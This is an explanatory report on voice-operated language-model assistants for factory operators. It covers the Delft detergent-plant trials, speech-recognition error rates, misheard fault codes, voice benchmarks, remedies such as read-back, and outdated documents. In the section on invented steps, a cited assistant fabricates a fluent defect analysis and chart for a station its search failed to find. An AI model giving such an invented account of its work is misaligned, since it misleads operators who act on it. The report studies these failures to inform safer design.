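# Voice-operated language-model assistants on the factory floor: errors, overtrust, oversight and accountability

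## How a spoken question becomes advice on the production line

A voice-operated assistant on the factory floor is a computer system that answers production workers' spoken questions, such as why a machine has stopped or whether to change a setting. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language (ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one). The workers who use it are operators, who run a machine or a production line, set it up for the next product and clear its faults, usually without any programming skills. Much of the information they need is in manuals, databases and old fault reports, or is known to a colleague on another shift. The assistant is meant to let operators get this information through conversation.

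Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced in July of that year that it was testing ChatGPT in vehicle production as a "universal, voice-based interface" for employees. It connected ChatGPT to its production data platform, MO360, so that employees who could not program could search the data by refining a question in dialogue. Quality engineers were to use the same tool to group faults. The trial also included the MO360 Support Bot, which was to take employees' queries at any hour on any company tablet, phone or laptop. Microsoft's cloud processed the voice input, anonymously according to the carmaker, while the production data stayed on the Mercedes-Benz platform. Jörg Burzer, the board member for production, said the company would extend ChatGPT to its whole production network after a successful pilot. The announcement gave no figures on how often the answers were right.

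### What factories use in 2026

Two years later, Mercedes-Benz staff could query data in plain language, but there was little sign of them doing so by voice. *Mercedes-Benz blends AI, humanoid robots and craftspeople at its Digital Factory Campus*, a report in the trade magazine Automotive Manufacturing Solutions on a 2025 visit to Berlin, describes chatbots that answer production questions and link each answer to an internal document. In one demonstration, the question was how high on a load carrier an RFID tag (a small radio label) has to sit. Another tool lets staff analyse paint-shop or supply data without knowing SQL, the usual language for querying databases. The report also describes "multi-agent" systems, in which several AI programs act as logistics, assembly, coding and data specialists and work together on an engineer's problem.

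Mercedes-Benz employees appear to type their questions to the factory chatbots. DriveSpark's *Mercedes-Benz Transforms Production Network By Integrating AI And Humanoid Robots* describes employees querying the factory databases "via chat". Mercedes-Benz's own overview of its AI, *Innovation along the entire value chain*, also describes chatbots for production data, but the only voice assistant it describes is the one in the cars. Mercedes-Benz (2025) also describes a general ChatGPT-based web application, open to employees across the company since late 2023, which is as much an office tool as a factory one.

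*AI manufacturing must start with workers*, an opinion piece in Newsweek (Holmes, 2026), cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of 600 executives at large companies with headquarters or operations in the United States. About 29 percent reported using AI or machine learning at the level of a facility or a network of facilities. That figure covers every sort of AI, including systems that workers don't talk to. *'It can outthink me'*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR (Hsu, 2026), describes one such system at a GE Appliances plant in Georgia, where cameras on the assembly lines are trained to detect errors. The share of companies with an assistant that answers operators' questions was presumably much lower, and the share with a spoken one lower still.

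Technicians at the Singapore site of Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial control equipment, use an assistant that draws on experienced workers' knowledge, data from the company's manufacturing software and the machines' manuals, according to *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how*, a feature on Microsoft's news site (Lim, 2026). One user previously leafed through hundreds of manual pages to find an error code and the recommended fix. This is good evidence that such assistants are in use outside the laboratory, but not that workers speak to them. In November, the chip company NVIDIA (2026) published a blueprint for AI agents that investigate production problems such as a failed circuit board, which is a design for others to build from rather than a system in use. The fullest public account of operators speaking to an assistant beside a production line comes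 from a research project at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, which used prototypes.

### One question, followed through the system

Suppose an operator on a detergent line sees foam in the filling machine. The display shows error code 33, and the line is running product 7508226. These details come from a test task that Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024), in *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, gave to factory staff in the Delft project. The staff typed the problem into a chat window, and the production line was simulated. Everything else in this example is invented, including the operator, the spoken words, what code 33 means, what the plant's documents contain and what becomes of the batch.

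The operator says into a headset, "The filler's foaming, error thirty-three, product seven-five-zero-eight-two-two-six, what should I do?" The microphone picks up the question along with noise from nearby machines. A speech recogniser then turns the speech into text, though some newer models process the sound directly. If the system gets a digit wrong at this stage, every later step uses the wrong digit.

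Next the system has to find information to base its answer on. A language model can explain in general terms why detergent foams, but its training doesn't cover this particular filler or what the plant has learned about this product. Assistants get that information in two main ways. One is retrieval, in which software searches the plant's own documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. A good search can match on meaning as well as on words, so a report about "suds coming over the top" turns up when someone asks about foam. The other is to query live machine data, such as the current line speed or the weights of the last canisters filled. The foaming question could well need both, since the documents may give one remedy for a line at full speed and another for a line just starting up.

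Everything then goes to the model as one piece of text, called a prompt. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Cognitive Assistants in Factories* (Kernan Freire, Foosherian and colleagues, 2023) describes the prompts for two assistants the team built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one for a textile factory and one for a detergent factory, with speech and text on a smartphone. Each prompt began with about 150 words of standing instructions, including a limit of about 50 words per answer and a general description of the machines. The detergent version then included about 2,000 words of earlier problem descriptions, covering about 30 issues. The operator's account of the symptoms, the machine component and the error code came next. The system also used that account to look for solutions that colleagues had recorded in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked items, and added any it found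 to the end of the prompt.

The model composes a reply from the text of this prompt and what it absorbed in training, without checking the filler itself. That explains a complaint in the 2023 paper. Factory representatives who tried the assistants were impressed by the accuracy of the answers and by how well the system handled badly phrased questions, but they sometimes got generic, useless replies, usually on topics where the prompt held too little information. If the prompt contains nothing about code 33, an assistant can still produce a sensible-sounding fifty-word reply about foam.

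Finally the system reads the reply aloud, shows it on a screen, or does both. A screen can also show where the advice came from. In the last version of the Delft assistant, the answer separated official documentation from colleagues' reports, and operators could open the source passages from a drop-down menu. An operator who only hears the reply gets neither of these. Response time also matters when a line has stopped. *Yantra AI* (2025), which describes an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for querying machine data, reports an average response time of 1.5 seconds. However, questions that combined several sources, such as machine health and energy trends, sometimes got incomplete answers. In the Delft factories, where the wireless network was poor, operators sometimes waited 30 seconds or got no help.

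Designers can choose how much of this chain to entrust to the language model. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe a system at two gas-fired power plants, which are not factories but have similar control equipment and similar reasons for caution. Their first prototype used an AI model to work out from printed diagrams how the plant's control logic fitted together. It took 3.1 hours on four high-end processors to process a 6,979-page document, and only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. The control engineers then mentioned that the original design software could export the same information in structured form. Fu and Gabriel recommend that the language model interpret the request and explain the result, while conventional software, which always gives the same output for the same input, fetches and assembles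 the technical evidence. For the filler, conventional software would look up code 33 in a database, and the model would put the entry into plain words.

### Four kinds of request

Workers can use the same voice interface for requests with very different stakes. The simplest is to look up an instruction. One task in the Delft tests was to find out how to perform a "prerun" on the line, and the textile assistant could explain how to pass weft threads (the crosswise threads in a fabric) through a guard on the loom. The answers to such requests are already in a document, where anyone can check them.

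Diagnosing a fault requires more, because the assistant has to suggest a cause or remedy that fits the symptoms the operator reports. In an example from the 2023 paper, a user reports that the label machine is placing labels crookedly and showing error 12. The assistant suggests resetting the machine and tightening a small bolt, then calling technical services if that fails. Crooked labels can presumably have more than one cause, so a remedy quoted accurately from a past report may still be wrong for the current fault.

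A process decision is a choice that changes how the product is made, such as line speed, temperature or whether to release a batch. One version of the Delft assistant advised operators to increase the line speed, reduce it or leave it alone. It gave reasons, such as how far the last canister's weight was above the minimum and how far the current speed was below the highest on record for that product. A separate statistical model trained on past production data, not the language model, produced this advice. An error in this kind of advice can be harder to see than a failed repair, because the line may keep running while it makes a worse product.

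A request can also be a command to a machine, in which case the system itself changes the setting or stops the line. With other requests, the operator decides whether to act on the answer. Kernan Freire and colleagues intended their assistants mainly to find relevant knowledge, and left judging the situation and acting on it largely to the operator.

In conversation, people move from one kind of request to the next without noticing. "What does error 33 mean?" is a lookup, "why is it foaming?" asks for a diagnosis, and "should I run slower?" asks for a process decision. If the assistant is connected to the controls, "slow it down, then" is a command. A plant that has tested its assistant only on lookups has little reason to trust it with commands.

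### Two years in two detergent factories

The Delft project tested assistants in four rounds of trials at two factories in different European countries. The factories made detergents in three eight-hour shifts a day, on lines that could switch between more than a hundred products and usually had two operators each. Management started the project to raise output, shorten training and make working methods more uniform, after noticing large differences in performance between shifts. About 40 people took part, some in more than one phase, and the researchers analysed 251 comments from interviews, survey answers, observation notes and sticky notes.

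| Phase | What people tried | Voice input | Large language model | Participants | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | A researcher playing the part of the assistant, over a headset at the line | Yes | No | 6 operators, with 2 managers and a technician observing | 18 |
| 2 | A chat assistant connected to a simulated line | No, text only | No | 11 operators and managers | 55 |
| 3 | A smartphone assistant connected to the real line | Yes, alongside text | GPT-3.5, for some functions | 5 operators, 3 managers | 60 |
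| 4 | An assistant answering from factory documents and operators' reports | Yes, alongside text | GPT-3.5 throughout | 8 operators, 5 managers | 118 |

The voice column is based on *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* (Kernan Freire, 2025), the doctoral thesis that includes the study. Only the last two phases combined voice with a large language model. The foaming-filler task was part of phase two, which used neither. Participants typed in the problem and did not have to act on the advice they received.

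The comments record opinions, so they cannot provide an error rate. Measuring one would require putting questions with known answers to the assistant and counting the wrong replies. Nine participants found the assistant useful for solving problems, which is encouraging, but an operator who believed a wrong answer might well have left a favourable comment. The later sessions were also short, at about half an hour each, which left little time for bad advice to come to light. The study has no figures for mishearing either, because the researchers left the problem of noise, accents and jargon in speech recognition outside its scope. It also used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

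The study is much better evidence of what people in the two plants wanted and what got in their way. The main attraction was faster problem solving. One operator liked being able to see what the team had done the last time the same fault occurred. Another estimated that a team on one line lost about half an hour a day, and a manager said that a few hours a week went on problems someone had already solved. These are estimates of the time lost now, and nobody measured how much of it the assistant saved. Participants expected beginners to gain most. Some managers had doubts, and one thought that an expert colleague, when present, might be quicker and more thorough.

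In phase one, noise interfered with the spoken conversations, and operators found the headsets uncomfortable over long periods. Factory jargon also made speech unreliable, so the researchers built the phase-two assistant for text only. In phase three, they brought speech back as an option alongside typing, which seems sensible because operators can type when speech doesn't work.

The documents were a less obvious problem. One operator said that the current standard working instructions dated from 2003 or 2004 and were still in Excel, in a "tangled mess". Meanwhile, the factory had modified machines and changed the speeds at which some products could run. Operators often avoided the existing fault-reporting system because they considered it unreliable, so there were few records of past problems for an assistant to retrieve. If the instruction for a foaming filler is twenty years old, an assistant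 that transcribes the question correctly and retrieves the right page may still give advice that no longer fits the machine.

Some operators also feared surveillance, and at least one covered a tracking camera with a sticker.

Much of this came from a disagreement between managers and operators about what the assistant was for. Managers wanted detailed records of every problem and a single best practice for all shifts. Operators wanted short exchanges with only enough detail to find a solution, and several were proud of methods they had worked out themselves. Managers saw idle operators who could have been writing reports, but operators said they had no time while running the line. The two sides were closer on faults that stopped production, because operators were more willing to learn from one another about these, so the researchers shifted the project towards them. Tuning the line for speed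 remained contentious. One experienced operator explained that some products have to run slower because they foam. A foaming filler therefore falls into both categories, because fixing the fault may mean changing the speed, which some operators would rather judge for themselves.

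## When the assistant mishears the question

Suppose the speech recogniser drops one word of the question about the foaming filler, so that "error thirty-three" becomes "error thirty". The assistant looks up code 30 and reads the correct remedy for it aloud. The operator, who is looking at code 33, now has good instructions for a different fault. This is an input error, meaning that the system answers a question the operator did not ask. An out-of-date remedy for code 33 would instead be a wrong answer to a correctly heard question. The two may sound equally confident over a headset, but updating the manual would fix only the out-of-date remedy, while the dropped word might need a better microphone.

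To tell whether the assistant misheard the question or answered it wrongly, someone has to compare the recording with the transcript, and then the transcript with the answer. This is harder with newer models that process sound directly, because they don't need a transcript. Input errors also include more than misheard words. An assistant may answer a remark meant for a colleague, or software may shorten the question before it reaches the language model and leave out a detail. If the operator misreads the display and says "thirty-two", the system has heard correctly and the mistake is the operator's, but the advice will be just as useless.

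### Word error rate and the missing digit

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with other words (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words the person spoke. In *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), a study of recordings from body-worn cameras, the recogniser made 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions in one passage of 484 words, which is 157 errors, or an error rate of 32.4%.

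According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best current system gets about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and between 5% and 12% when they speak spontaneously. In 2005, the best systems had error rates of around 20 to 30%.

Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so a rate of 5% can include errors that matter on a factory floor. The operator's question about the filler is 18 words long, counting "thirty" and "three" separately. If the transcript loses "three", the error rate is 5.6%, and the wrong fault code sends the operator to the wrong remedy. Losing "the" instead gives the same rate but makes no difference to the answer. Losing "the", "should" and "I" would triple the rate, but any current language model would still interpret the question correctly.

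Long numbers are more likely to be misheard, because every digit has to be right. If the recogniser gets each digit right 99% of the time, and errors on different digits are independent, the chance of getting all seven digits of product 7508226 right is 0.99⁷, or about 93%. Roughly one spoken product number in 15 would be wrong. To get 99% of such numbers right, the recogniser could get only about one digit in 700 wrong. Independence is a simplification, since a burst of noise may well spoil several neighbouring digits at once. In that case the errors would be concentrated in fewer numbers, and somewhat more than 93% of the numbers would be right.

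Tests of voice models that operate software show a similar weakness with details. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) uses speech with real hesitations and self-corrections. The model has to choose the right software tool and pass it the right details, such as a date or an order number. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime got the details right 68% of the time and completed 60% of the tasks. Alibaba later ran OpenAI's newer GPT-Realtime-2 on the same benchmark for its technical report, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026). The newer model picked the right tool 96% of the time but got the details right only 66% of the time. Some of these failures were probably not mishearings, because a model can hear every word of "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" correctly and still book the Tuesday. On a factory floor, an assistant with this weakness could seem to be working because it reliably recognises a request to look up a fault code,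 even when it looks up the wrong code.

### Noise, other voices and accents

Factory noise interfered with the spoken conversations in the Delft trials. Published results on noise differ a good deal, partly because the word covers several kinds of sound. A recogniser can presumably separate a voice from a steady hum more easily than from another voice, which contains the same kinds of sound it is trying to detect. A filling machine running normally might therefore cause less trouble than two colleagues talking about it. A recogniser also needs to be trained on such sounds. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, describe a small recogniser that runs on a five-dollar chip. When they trained a first version further on clean recordings of people reading aloud, it lost much of its robustness, so they added noise, music and the babble of other voices to the training material.

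Speech recognition also makes more errors in louder places. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026) describes an assistant that runs offline on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Its word error rate was 4.1% in a quiet room at 30 decibels, 6.8% in office noise at 50 decibels, and 14.2% in a public place at 70 decibels, which is still quieter than many production halls.

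By contrast, a robot at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka seems to have recognised speech well despite noise. In a laboratory test described in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026), one person spoke to the robot from about a metre away. The system got 6.71% of characters wrong without added noise and 7.18% with loud noise playing from speakers. These character error rates are not comparable with word error rates. When the same person spoke into a hand-held microphone, with no robot, the error rate was 7.87%, so differences of this size may be chance. The test is too small to settle much, but it shows that speech recognition can still work at conversational distance in loud surroundings.

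Errors caused by noise are harder to spot when the misheard sentence is still fluent. If the assistant hears a different part name, for example, the sentence has no obvious gap that might prompt it to ask again.

Other people's speech can also trigger answers nobody asked for. In Alibaba's tests, GPT-Realtime-2 responded to background speech 72% of the time, and to the user's remarks to somebody else 60% of the time. Alibaba's new model did so 13% and 3% of the time. Its previous version had responded to background speech 73% of the time, so the problem looks fixable, though Alibaba was testing its own product. A production line usually has two operators, who talk to each other. People also talk to themselves while they work, as *SIGMACOLLAB* (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2025) observed in recordings of people doing practical tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant has to recognise that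 a muttered "no, that's the wrong one" is not a question.

The evidence on accents is harder to interpret. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded researchers with Australian, Indian and Chinese accents discussing papers on language technology. A version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser had a word error rate of 18.2% on the Australian speaker and 9.6% on the Indian speaker. For CrisperWhisper, a variant built for word-for-word transcripts, the rates were 5.1% and 4.1%. However, the study had only one speaker per accent, so it can't separate the effect of accent from other differences between the speakers. The team also used CrisperWhisper's output as the starting point for the correct transcripts, which may have lowered its measured error rate.

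The larger effects in PAREDA came from speed and noise. When the researchers played the recordings one and a half times faster, CrisperWhisper's error rate on the Australian speaker rose from 5.1% to 25.6%. This matters on the factory floor because an operator whose line has just stopped is likely to talk fast. Added white noise raised the error rate from 5.1% to 10.9% on the Australian speaker and from 4.4% to 27.7% on the Chinese speaker.

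Mixed languages are common in factories, where someone may ask a question in Polish and name the part in English. There is little published evidence on how well voice assistants handle this. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant for people with memory problems. The team found that a version of Whisper running on local hardware did worse in noise and when speakers switched languages, and they chose a commercial service for its accuracy. The paper doesn't give an error rate for mixed-language speech.

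### Words the recogniser has rarely met

Every plant has its own names for parts, products and faults, and few of them will appear in the training data of a recogniser trained on general speech. PAREDA is a useful stand-in for factory speech because its speakers used plenty of specialist vocabulary, though they sat in quiet rooms. Jin and colleagues analysed the errors of Whisper-tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, and report average error rates of 45.8% for 54 technical terms and 7.6% for 46 common grammatical words.

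The 45.8% error rate appears to be an average over terms, in which a word that came up once counts as much as a word that came up ten times. The technical terms came up 117 times in the test recordings, and the recogniser got 35 of those wrong, which is about 30%. An operator is more likely to experience an error rate near 30%, since common terms make up most of what people say. But the recogniser seems to do worst on rarer terms, since the average is higher when every term counts equally. On a production line, rarer terms could include the name of a part that seldom fails.

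The mistakes also looked like ordinary English. "Parser" became "person", "stemmers" became "standard", and "how many n grams they get right" became "how many enzymes they get ripe". A language model might detect the error in the last of these but miss "person" in place of "parser".

Before any extra training, the medium-sized Whisper model had a word error rate of 13.5% on PAREDA. Training on a large general collection of accented English raised the rate slightly, to 15.8%, but further training on PAREDA itself cut it to 4.5%. The same three people spoke in the training and test recordings, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with their voices. That would be fine for a plant with a stable workforce, but that part of the gain might not carry over to a temporary worker.

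SigmaCollab is closer to factory work, because its participants were using their hands. Bohus and colleagues recorded 21 Microsoft employees, each wearing a headset, in 85 sessions of tasks such as fitting skateboard wheels or replacing a hard drive. The assistant read out instructions and answered questions. The word error rate averaged 20.2% per session. The component that detects when someone is speaking missed speech or detected it wrongly for a time equal to 12.4% of the total speaking time.

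An error rate of 20% is high for a laboratory without factory noise, but it is best read as a result of the team's choice of speech recogniser. They used the smallest and fastest English version of Whisper because their previous service was too slow. A better recogniser would surely have made fewer errors, but a plant that wants quick answers from a cheap local device may face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. Participants still completed 75% of the tasks correctly, excluding system failures. They could also read the instructions on a virtual panel, so this does not show that the misheard words were harmless.

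### Spoken phrasing and automatic tidying

Even a perfect transcript of speech differs from a typed question, because people hesitate, restart sentences and put the important part last when they speak. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested how much this affects language models' answers. They built a tool called HIVE, which alters a written question in one of 17 ways to imitate speech, software that cleans up dictation, or typing errors. They gave five models the original and altered versions of questions from three sets of arithmetic problems, a programming test and two multiple-choice tests, and scored about 550,000 answers.

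| Change to the question | Change in accuracy, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Spoken version, shortened by a language model | −24.1% |
| Spoken version, wording tightened but order kept | −7.0% or −8.1%, depending on the model doing it |
| Spoken version with "um" and the like removed | −7.6% |
| Conversational speech | −7.4% |
| Speech in the style of a prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Typing: random wrong letters | −5.9% |
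| Typing: neighbouring key | −5.0% |
| Typing: swapped letters | −2.8% |
| Typing: missing spaces | −0.9% |

On average, the spoken versions in the table lowered accuracy by 9.7%, and the typing errors lowered it by 3.0%. Shortening lowered accuracy by far the most, cutting the share of correct answers on one set of school arithmetic problems from about 72% to 46%. Removing the hesitations did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the rearranged sentences were more of a problem than the "ums".

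Hu and colleagues attribute the results to how much of the original wording survives. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and shortening left only 52% of the original tokens in place. Part of the loss was an input error in the strict sense, because shortening sometimes changed the question's meaning. When the team counted only the questions that a language model judged to have kept their meaning, the loss from shortening fell from 24.1% to 14.9%. The rest came from models giving worse answers to the same question. If an operator says that the filler foams "but only at full speed, and only since we changed the caps", a summary might reduce this to "filler foaming, error 33".

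The difference between speech and typing was 6 to 7 percentage points on arithmetic and programming, where the models had to work out and write their own answers, but it disappeared on the multiple-choice tests, where they only had to pick from the answers supplied. This may mean spoken phrasing matters less when an assistant picks a fault from a short list than when it has to reason about line speed, but nobody has tested that in a factory.

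There are good reasons not to apply the percentages to a real assistant. All five models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and the researchers warn that real voice products use far stronger ones. The speech was also simulated, with a language model rewriting the questions in a spoken style and no recogniser involved. One of the alterations swapped words for others that sound the same. This barely hurt performance, but it made at most three swaps per question and left out number words, so the study doesn't show what happens when fault code 33 turns into 30. Its warning about software that rewrites the question is more useful to a plant, since that step is optional.

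When Hu and colleagues let one model reason at length before answering, the losses from typing errors almost vanished. The loss from conversational speech fell only from 6.4 to 5.5 percentage points, and shortening became more harmful. With more reasoning, the model can presumably work out a misspelt word that is still recognisable, but it can't recover a condition missing from the text. The test covered only one small model and 164 problems, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

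### Completing a whole task by voice

An input error early in a conversation can spoil everything after it. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, such as changing a booking or exchanging a purchase. A language model with a synthetic voice played the customer. The assistant passed a task only if the company's database ended up in the correct state and the customer got the right information.

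OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of these tasks in text. Voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, completed 31 to 51% with clean speech. With realistic speech, which added varied accents, background noise, a poor phone line and interruptions, they completed 26 to 38%.

Mishearing does not explain the whole gap. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't, completed only 54% of the tasks in text, slightly more than the best voice model did with clean speech. Most of the fall from 85% to 51% may therefore reflect weaker reasoning in the voice models, and the further fall to 38% is a better guide to the effect of difficult audio.

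The researchers also examined 91 failed conversations, chosen from tasks that models could complete under easier conditions. The first serious error was a transcription error by the assistant in 26 of them and a mistake in its reasoning in 29. The rest included invented facts, long silences and faults in the simulated customer. Names and email addresses stood out among the transcription errors. The models often got them wrong even when the customer spelled them out letter by letter, and then could not find the customer's account. Product numbers are similar, because every character matters and context gives little help.

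The researchers also added one difficulty at a time to the shop tasks. Noise lowered the average success rate by 4 percentage points, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and accents by 10. The accent effect ranged from 1 point for Google's model to 18 for xAI's. Because the accents were synthetic, the researchers treat these figures as indicative only. Still, a plant with a multilingual workforce could get very different results from two products that look equally good in a demonstration.

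Newer voice models do much better. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later post from the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, with the largest jump, 29 points, coming from an xAI voice model that reasons before it answers. The 67% appears to be for realistic speech, because subtracting the 29 points gives 38%, the earlier best under those conditions. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, a second-hand account, reports that the same xAI model scored only 52% in a separate run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

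Other tests give even higher scores, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Alibaba reports 82% for its own model on a version of τ-Voice in which the two sides take turns and the assistant replies in text. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 44% on that version. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the same OpenAI model has a success rate of 90%, and xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 has 95%. Because GPT-Realtime-2's scores differ so much between tests, neither is a good predictor of how it would perform on a detergent line. The improvement within τ-Voice is evidence of progress, but none of these tests involves a factory. An operator's headset may give clearer sound than a bad phone line, but a factory has louder machines and more unusual vocabulary.

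### Remedies, and the errors they miss

A headset puts the microphone close to the mouth, so the voice is louder relative to the machines. Banfi, Felici and colleagues (2026) used an industrial headset in the *EBuddy* pilot, where six people scanned a damaged turbine part and prepared its repair with spoken commands. The system was workable for people with little technical background, but the paper gives no error rate for the speech recognition. Comfort also matters, since operators in the Delft project disliked wearing headsets for long.

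Software that filters out noise does not always improve transcription. In the body-camera study, a neural network meant to clean up the speech consistently increased transcription errors, while evening out the loudness did not. Filters can remove parts of the sound that the recogniser needs. Changing the microphone won't add the name of a valve to the recogniser's vocabulary. A button that the operator holds down while speaking would stop the assistant from answering most remarks to colleagues, but it would occupy one hand.

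**Vocabulary lists** help the recogniser with jargon. Banfi and colleagues gave theirs a text prompt containing the technical terms for the job, which they say greatly improves word detection, citing earlier work. Their system also compared each transcript only with the commands that were valid at that step of the procedure. If the transcript was within two characters of a valid command, or close enough by other measures, the system carried out that command. Otherwise it did nothing. This matching works well for a short list of distinct commands but poorly for an open question such as "why is it foaming?", because there is no list of everything an operator might want to know.

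Vocabulary lists also do little to prevent misheard numbers. "Thirty" and "thirty-three" are both already in any recogniser's vocabulary, and both may be valid fault codes. Tolerant matching doesn't help either, since a misheard code that is itself valid will exactly match the wrong entry.

Checking numbers against the plant's records can catch some of these errors, because the assistant can ask again when a number isn't there. This works better for long numbers than for short ones. There are ten million possible seven-digit numbers, so if a plant assigns them at random to a hundred products, a misheard product number has only about a one in 100,000 chance of matching another product. Plants often give related products neighbouring numbers, which raises the risk. Two-digit fault codes have only a hundred possible values, and if the machine uses most of them, a misheard code will usually match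 a real one.

**Terminology correction** uses a language model to repair the transcript after recognition. The system in *Agentic-GER* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reads the whole transcript, picks out suspicious phrases, reruns the recogniser on them and decides what the speaker probably said. In one transcript of a talk about medical devices, doctors were "walking around with death certificates". Rerunning the recogniser gave "deathscapes", and the system correctly settled on "stethoscopes", which was related to a word that had come up earlier.

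Correcting Whisper transcripts with the best language model cut the error rate for technical terms from 35.1% to 22.2% in Chinese, but only from 14.7% to 13.6% in English. Omitted words were the main difficulty, since they leave no suspicious word in the transcript to correct. They made up 43% of the English terminology errors, and correction reduced them by just 0.4% in the one model that the researchers analysed in detail.

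An operator's question is harder to correct than a long talk because it provides little context. When the researchers corrected Chinese transcripts one segment at a time, without the rest of the recording, technical terms became slightly more accurate but the overall error rate rose from 3.1% to 3.4%. "Error thirty" is also a sensible phrase, so nothing would mark it as a mistake. Correction could turn "the fillers foreman" back into "the filler's foaming", and the operator would still get the remedy for the wrong code.

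In a **read-back**, the assistant repeats the important details before acting on them: "Error three-zero, product seven-five-zero-eight-two-two-six. Is that right?" Only the operator can check them, because only the operator can see the display. If 7% of product numbers are wrong and operators catch nine out of ten of those, the error rate falls to 0.7%. Nine out of ten is an optimistic assumption for the end of a night shift, since people may check a number they hear less carefully than one they see. Reading the digits one by one makes "three-zero" hard to confuse with "three-three".

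Read-back will not catch an error in something the assistant leaves out. If it repeats only the code and the product, the operator may say yes without noticing that it missed "only at full speed". Read-back also fails if the operator has misread the display and hears the same wrong number back. The assistant can mishear corrections too. τ-Voice shows that spelling out a name does not guarantee that the system gets it right. *SpeechGym* (2026) reports that a voice model recovered after a mishearing in 42% of tasks, and in 62% after training designed for voice agents. That is a useful gain, but an operator who has repeated a correction twice will still want a keypad.

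The assistant can **take identifiers from the machine** instead of from the operator's speech. The filler already displays code 33, and the line's control system records which product is running. If the assistant reads both directly, the operator only has to say "it's foaming, what should I do?", which contains no digits to mishear. This looks like the strongest remedy for codes and product numbers, although none of these studies measured how many errors it prevents.

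Connecting the assistant to the machine's fault codes can also cause errors. If an operator asks about a fault on the neighbouring machine, or about a code that someone cleared five minutes ago, the assistant may hear the question correctly but attach the wrong code to it. Showing the code and the machine's name on a screen would let the operator notice. The connection also covers only what the machine records. The filler may have no sensor for foam, and it doesn't record that the trouble began with the new caps. The assistant still depends on the operator for those details, so the operator's words should reach the language model as spoken, without automatic shortening.

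## When the question is heard correctly and the advice is wrong

Suppose the operator says that the filler is foaming and showing error 33. The assistant transcribes this correctly, but its advice still doesn't help. This can happen in four main ways.

The assistant may fabricate, which means naming a step, fact or value that doesn't exist in the source. For example, it may tell the operator to open a vent valve that this filler doesn't have. It may pick a real step from the plant's troubleshooting procedure that doesn't apply to what the operator reported, which *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) calls forced mapping. It may accurately repeat an instruction that is out of date or was never right. Or it may name the most likely cause, based on good evidence, when the actual cause is something else.

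### Invented steps and misapplied ones

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a manufacturing assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, that had to report on defects at "the bonding station". It searched the database for BOND-1, but no station had that identifier, and the bonding station was listed as S4. The assistant still fabricated a fluent analysis, complete with a chart of failure modes. The bonding station actually had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. Such errors are a particular risk when an assistant combines live machine data, because the reader sees the analysis but not the search behind it.

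Software can catch an invented station by checking its name against a list of real ones. The same kind of check can't catch forced mapping, because a misapplied step is still a real step and would be on the list.

Misapplied facts may also be more common than invented ones. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software documentation, found invented content in 6.1% of submissions but false descriptions of real features in 36.6%. Many of these descriptions presented something true only under narrow conditions as true in general. A factory assistant would make the same mistake if it gave an operator who was starting up a line a remedy meant for one running at full speed.

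### Accurate answers from outdated documents

An assistant can repeat an instruction perfectly and still be wrong, if the instruction is as old as the ones in the Delft project.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how easily outdated documents mislead models on questions they otherwise answer correctly. They collected 317 cases of changed official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any documents. Given one outdated document per question, it got 74 of those 83 wrong.

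Outdated documents misled the models more often when the models were told to follow the document. The documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers without that instruction and 66% with it. For a Qwen model, the figures were 37% and 75%. This is a problem for factories, because telling an assistant to follow the documents is the obvious way to stop it from making things up. A factory assistant may be even easier to mislead, because no model learns in training that a particular plant replaced its nozzles last spring, whereas GPT-5.5 had learned the current medical guidance.

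Putting dates on the documents helped little. Stating when the old guidance stopped applying worked much better, though someone has to write that statement. With it, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 test cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less, which matters to a plant that runs its assistant on a cheap local device. For the filler, "applies only to the nozzles used before March" is therefore more useful than "issued in 2004".

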